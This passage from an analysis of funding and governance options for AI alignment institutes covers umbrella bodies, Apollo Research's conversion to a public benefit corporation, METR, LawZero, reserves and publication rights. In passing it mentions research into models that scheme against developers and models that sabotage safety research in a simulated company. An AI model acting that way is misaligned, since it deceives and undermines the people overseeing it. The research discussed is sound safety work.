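An umbrella body would be more permanent. It would hold eligibility for public funding, prepare accounts and run payroll for several alignment groups, each with its own research director. In the UK the umbrella itself would probably need three years of accounts, but a group that joined in the fourth year could apply for UKRI grants immediately. The umbrella would have to employ researchers as well as accountants, since UKRI requires in-house research capacity.

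Sharing an audit does not always save money. If five American groups each spend $300,000 of federal awards a year, each is below the $1 million threshold for a Single Audit. Under one umbrella organization, they would spend $1.5 million together and need a Single Audit. At the rough price given earlier, that would cost each group $3,000 to $7,000 a year, which may be worth paying to get a better finance office.

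An umbrella would find limits on bids harder to avoid. Even with ten groups, it could lead only two X-Labs proposals per topic, so the groups would have to compete to submit them. It could also fail the X-Labs autonomy test if its finance office could block a group's purchases. Its charter should therefore allow it to veto a group's decisions only on legal, financial or safety grounds, and let a group leave with its staff, software and grants.

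None of the organisations compared here is an alignment umbrella of this kind. The nearest precedent, the Max Planck Society, has a large public budget, which a new umbrella would lack.

### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers and users. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, and it reported after its first year that UK AISI had paid it to develop tests for deception. A group without its own legal identity can evidently earn public money quickly if a government needs its expertise.

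Those contracts did not give Apollo a secure income. In its 18-month update, Apollo Research (2024) was still seeking recurring seven-figure donations, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It argued that a non-profit could not keep up with the growing demand for safety research and testing. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help build it. Investors are more likely to back a public benefit corporation than a charity because they can own shares in it. OpenAI made a similar move in 2025 to attract capital, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

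Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company paid the non-profit that amount. Without that payment, investors would have received donor-funded work for free. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's policy work and some of its research, while a separate team develops products that monitor AI coding agents.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders. The board had three seats at the time, so one independent director held a third of the votes, and two would hold the same share on a board of six. They can put the mission ahead of profit, but the other directors can outvote them unless the company gives them further powers.

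Luthien, another AI safety group that is becoming a public benefit corporation, has chosen different protections. It created a board seat for a "mission guardian" but postponed filling it indefinitely. Its founders hold shares with seven times the normal votes, which protects the mission only as long as they remain committed to it.

Apollo has grown since the change, opening an office in San Francisco and planning another in Washington for June 2026, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). But it now has two potential conflicts that its old form avoided. It sells monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of AI agents, which may include developers whose models it assesses, and its investors may want quicker returns than fundamental research can provide. As a company with investors, it also could not become an independent research organisation in the UK.

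### METR, Redwood and FAR.AI as non-profits

METR has remained a non-profit and accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. Its supporters include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a technical contract with the European AI Office. It has gained public funders in both the UK and the EU while remaining primarily a research institute rather than a government contractor.

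METR's independence slows its hiring. Its founder, Barnes, explained that METR has to recruit people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that their rapidly rising pay makes fundraising a constraint.

Redwood Research and FAR.AI are also non-profits, but they would fare differently if a funder left, because Redwood has one very large donor and FAR.AI has at least five major ones. Neither needed public money to reach an income of tens of millions of dollars.

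### LawZero's shortcut to public money

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, obtained large-scale public funding 15 months after its launch. It is building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and limit what they do. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

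In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The total is over US$200 million, roughly six times the Alignment Project's total funding.

The award looks more like a political decision than the result of a research competition. The two governments had already named LawZero as a potential partner in a joint declaration on 14 February 2026 (summarised by the AI Governance Tracker). Bengio's reputation must have helped, and LawZero's board may have too, though few founders could assemble such a group in seven months. In January LawZero (2026) had appointed the founder of the Nike Foundation as chair and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as a director. Its other new appointees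 included a former head of government.

Even so, LawZero's case changes the advice for founders, because it shows that a ministry can fund a young non-profit directly, before a research council recognises it. In return, the ministry may gain influence over where the institute works. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computing in Canada. Canada's AI minister said the investment would help to build AI "on Canadian terms".

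LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate its research from government pressure. Its legal form alone cannot do this if two governments, Canada and Germany, come to supply most of its income. Two government funders are still better than one, provided Germany's payments would continue if Canada's stopped.

### Government laboratories and shared facilities

A government laboratory does not have to prove its eligibility or apply for grants. UK AISI's researchers can also do work similar to an independent institute's. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in a simulated AI company.

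But a government laboratory may need the goodwill of companies and of other governments. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from UK AISI, the second such refusal in a month for Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government had asked American developers not to share them, but it dropped the request in October (Linford, 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*). An independent British institute might have had the same problem, without a minister to raise it with the US government.

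A university consortium would be better suited to running shared computers than to setting a research agenda. AURA runs telescopes that many astronomers use, and a similar body could run a large cluster for alignment researchers. The member universities would first have to agree on costs and control, and then persuade an agency to pay. An alignment institute could use the cluster without joining the consortium, so it would not have to give the members any say in what it studies.

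### Growth from £3 million to £30 million

A hypothetical institute grows from £3 million to £30 million a year over six years. At the start, one donor gives £2.4 million and another gives £0.6 million. By the end, they give £9 million and £6 million a year, and two public agencies also give £9 million and £6 million, through five grants of £3 million a year each. The grants pay 80% of the full cost of the work they fund, as UKRI's normally do.

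The comparison below assumes that the charity and the company each aim to hold reserves equal to three months' spending. It also assumes that the company replaces grants with public contracts, won at full price with a 10% profit margin, and replaces the two donors with an AI developer and other customers.

| | University centre | Standalone charity | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
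| Reserves, start to end | In the university's accounts | £0.75m to £7.5m, all from donors | £0.75m to £7.5m, from profits and investors |
| Grants and finance staff | 1 to 3, plus the central office | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8, plus sales staff |
| Largest funder's share | 80% to 30% | 80% to 30% | 80% to 30%, but the largest may be an AI developer |
| Cost of one cancelled £3m award over six months | £1.5m, if the university keeps the staff | £1.5m, a fifth of reserves | About £1.4m, from reserves or investors |
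| Who could halt all the work | The university | The charity's own board | The directors, whom shareholders can replace |

The charity's position looks much safer at the end, when its concentration index is equivalent to having nearly four equal funders, up from about 1.5. Employing eight people to handle grants and finance at £70,000 each would cost £560,000, less than 2% of income. This estimate allows one person for each public grant and three for payroll, purchasing and audit, so a funder with unusually heavy reporting rules could raise the cost.

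The less obvious cost is the fifth of each project's budget that public grants don't cover. Public grants worth £15 million support £18.75 million of work, so the charity has to add £3.75 million from its donors. That leaves £11.25 million for research it chooses freely, which is not quite four times what it had before the institute grew tenfold. Publicly funded projects take up 62.5% of its spending, although public money makes up half its income.

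Building reserves reduces the free money further. The charity needs to add £6.75 million to its reserves over six years, or more than £1.1 million a year, and it cannot normally save from project grants. If the agencies pay six weeks after each month ends, unpaid claims will peak at about £3.1 million. The charity should count only the remaining £4.4 million of its reserves as emergency cash.

Five grant agreements protect the charity much less than five funders would. One cancelled award would hurt the charity but not endanger it. If the larger agency ended all three of its grants at once, the same six months would cost £4.5 million, three-fifths of the reserves.

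A university could lend the centre money through such a crisis or move its staff to other projects, but it might also take the opportunity to close the centre. The company can charge the full cost of its work and would earn £1.5 million a year before tax from its public contracts, but its customers would choose most of its research questions. A charity that secured the public half of its income as core funding would do best, because it could direct nearly the whole £30 million itself.

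### An endowment

At a 4% withdrawal rate, an institute needs an endowment of £75 million to replace one £3 million award indefinitely, and £375 million to replace the public half of its funding. The Whitehead and Broad institutes had donors who could provide endowments, and Perimeter built up investments that now serve the same purpose.

Most alignment institutes could not raise £75 million, and many would not want to. That sum would fund the £30 million-a-year institute for two and a half years, and researchers who expect transformative AI within that time would rather spend the money now. A better target for these institutes is a smaller reserve that covers the loss of their largest funder.

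### A ceiling on any funder's share

An institute can cap each funder's share of its income at, say, 30%. The £30 million institute would lose no income under this cap, because its largest funders are exactly at the limit. The £3 million institute, with only £0.6 million from elsewhere, could accept about £257,000 from its main donor and would have to turn down more than £2.1 million.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, illustrates the difficulty. Its *Support us* page lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Under a 30% ceiling, Epoch would need about $53 million from other sources to accept all of that money in one year. A young institute could instead adopt a ceiling that falls over time, perhaps from 80% to 50% and then to 30%.

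Ceilings can also apply to a class of donor. METR was once willing to take money from employees of AI companies if it made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers, but it now accepts no money from these employees. This is a strong rule for an organization that judges those companies, but it is expensive because it rules out donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy staff.

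### Staggered grants

If the institute's five public grants each last five years and one ends each year, only £3 million, or a tenth of its income, is at risk in any year, compared with half if they all end in the same year. Perimeter benefits from staggered end dates, because its agreements with Ontario and the federal government end two years apart.

Staggering grant end dates takes staff time, because the institute is always preparing a renewal. At NSF's success rate, it might have to write about five new proposals to replace each lost grant, which would take 600 hours by NSF's estimate. The institute can ask for an award of four or six years instead of five to separate the end dates, but funders set their own timetables and may refuse.

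### Written publication rights

An institute that gets access to a company's models can lose control over its findings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, because METR had received sensitive information. Four AI companies could also approve which non-public evidence about them METR published in its first Frontier Risk Report.

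In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The information companies most want to keep secret can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

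In November, Apollo won clearer terms for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

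These rights let readers know that something is missing, which METR's June agreement did not guarantee, but they do not give Apollo full access. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as its employees.

Secrecy also makes an institute harder to run as it grows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are studying, and they refer to it by codename. Their colleagues can't check their work or step in when someone leaves. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, an institute that worked with four companies might need four separate teams.

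### An independent scientific board

A committee of outside scientists can tell a board whether the research is good before a funder does. Perimeter has one. An alignment institute could ask six scientists to visit for three days every two years. The main expenses would be fees and travel, and the institute's own researchers would need time to prepare.

Independent reviewers are harder to find. The field is small, and many senior researchers work for AI companies, share the institute's main donor or hope to hire its staff. Reviewers from neighbouring subjects, such as cryptography or statistics, would have fewer conflicts but might not recognise an important alignment result. The institute should publish the reviewers' interests and at least a summary of their report.

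A scientific committee only gives advice, so it cannot stop a funder from leaving or a board from giving in to pressure. LawZero's advisory council can offer contacts, while Apollo's mission director has a vote. An institute that wants scientists to protect its agenda should put some of them on the governing board and give them the right to publish their objections if the board overrules them.

### The case against large institutes

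Universities can reasonably argue that public money for alignment should go to them first. They train the PhD students whom institutes later hire, and a professor's students may take a method to companies and governments that would never read an institute's papers. If the £30 million institute recruits ten professors by offering much higher pay, it gains ten researchers, but the field may lose the students those professors would have taught. Joint appointments reduce this loss but give universities some influence over hiring.

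AI companies have a different advantage in that they can study a model while training it. Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. A large institute with its own building and computers would still lack this access, so for research on unreleased models, the next £5 million might achieve more if spent on a small embedded team than on a bigger headquarters. This objection is weaker for mathematical research, which the institute can do without any company's permission.

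Choosing between one large institute and many small groups is harder. Suppose each new approach to alignment has a 10% chance of success. Ten groups that try ten independent approaches have a 65% chance that at least one will work, while one institute that concentrates on three has a 27% chance. But if each approach needs £10 million a year of computing and engineering, ten groups with £3 million each may all fail because none can afford a proper test.

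A large institute can also run ten independent teams if its director is willing to let them disagree. Ten small groups may be less varied than they appear. If they all apply to Coefficient Giving and tailor their proposals to what they think it wants, they may pursue only three or four approaches between them, even though each has its own board and accounts.
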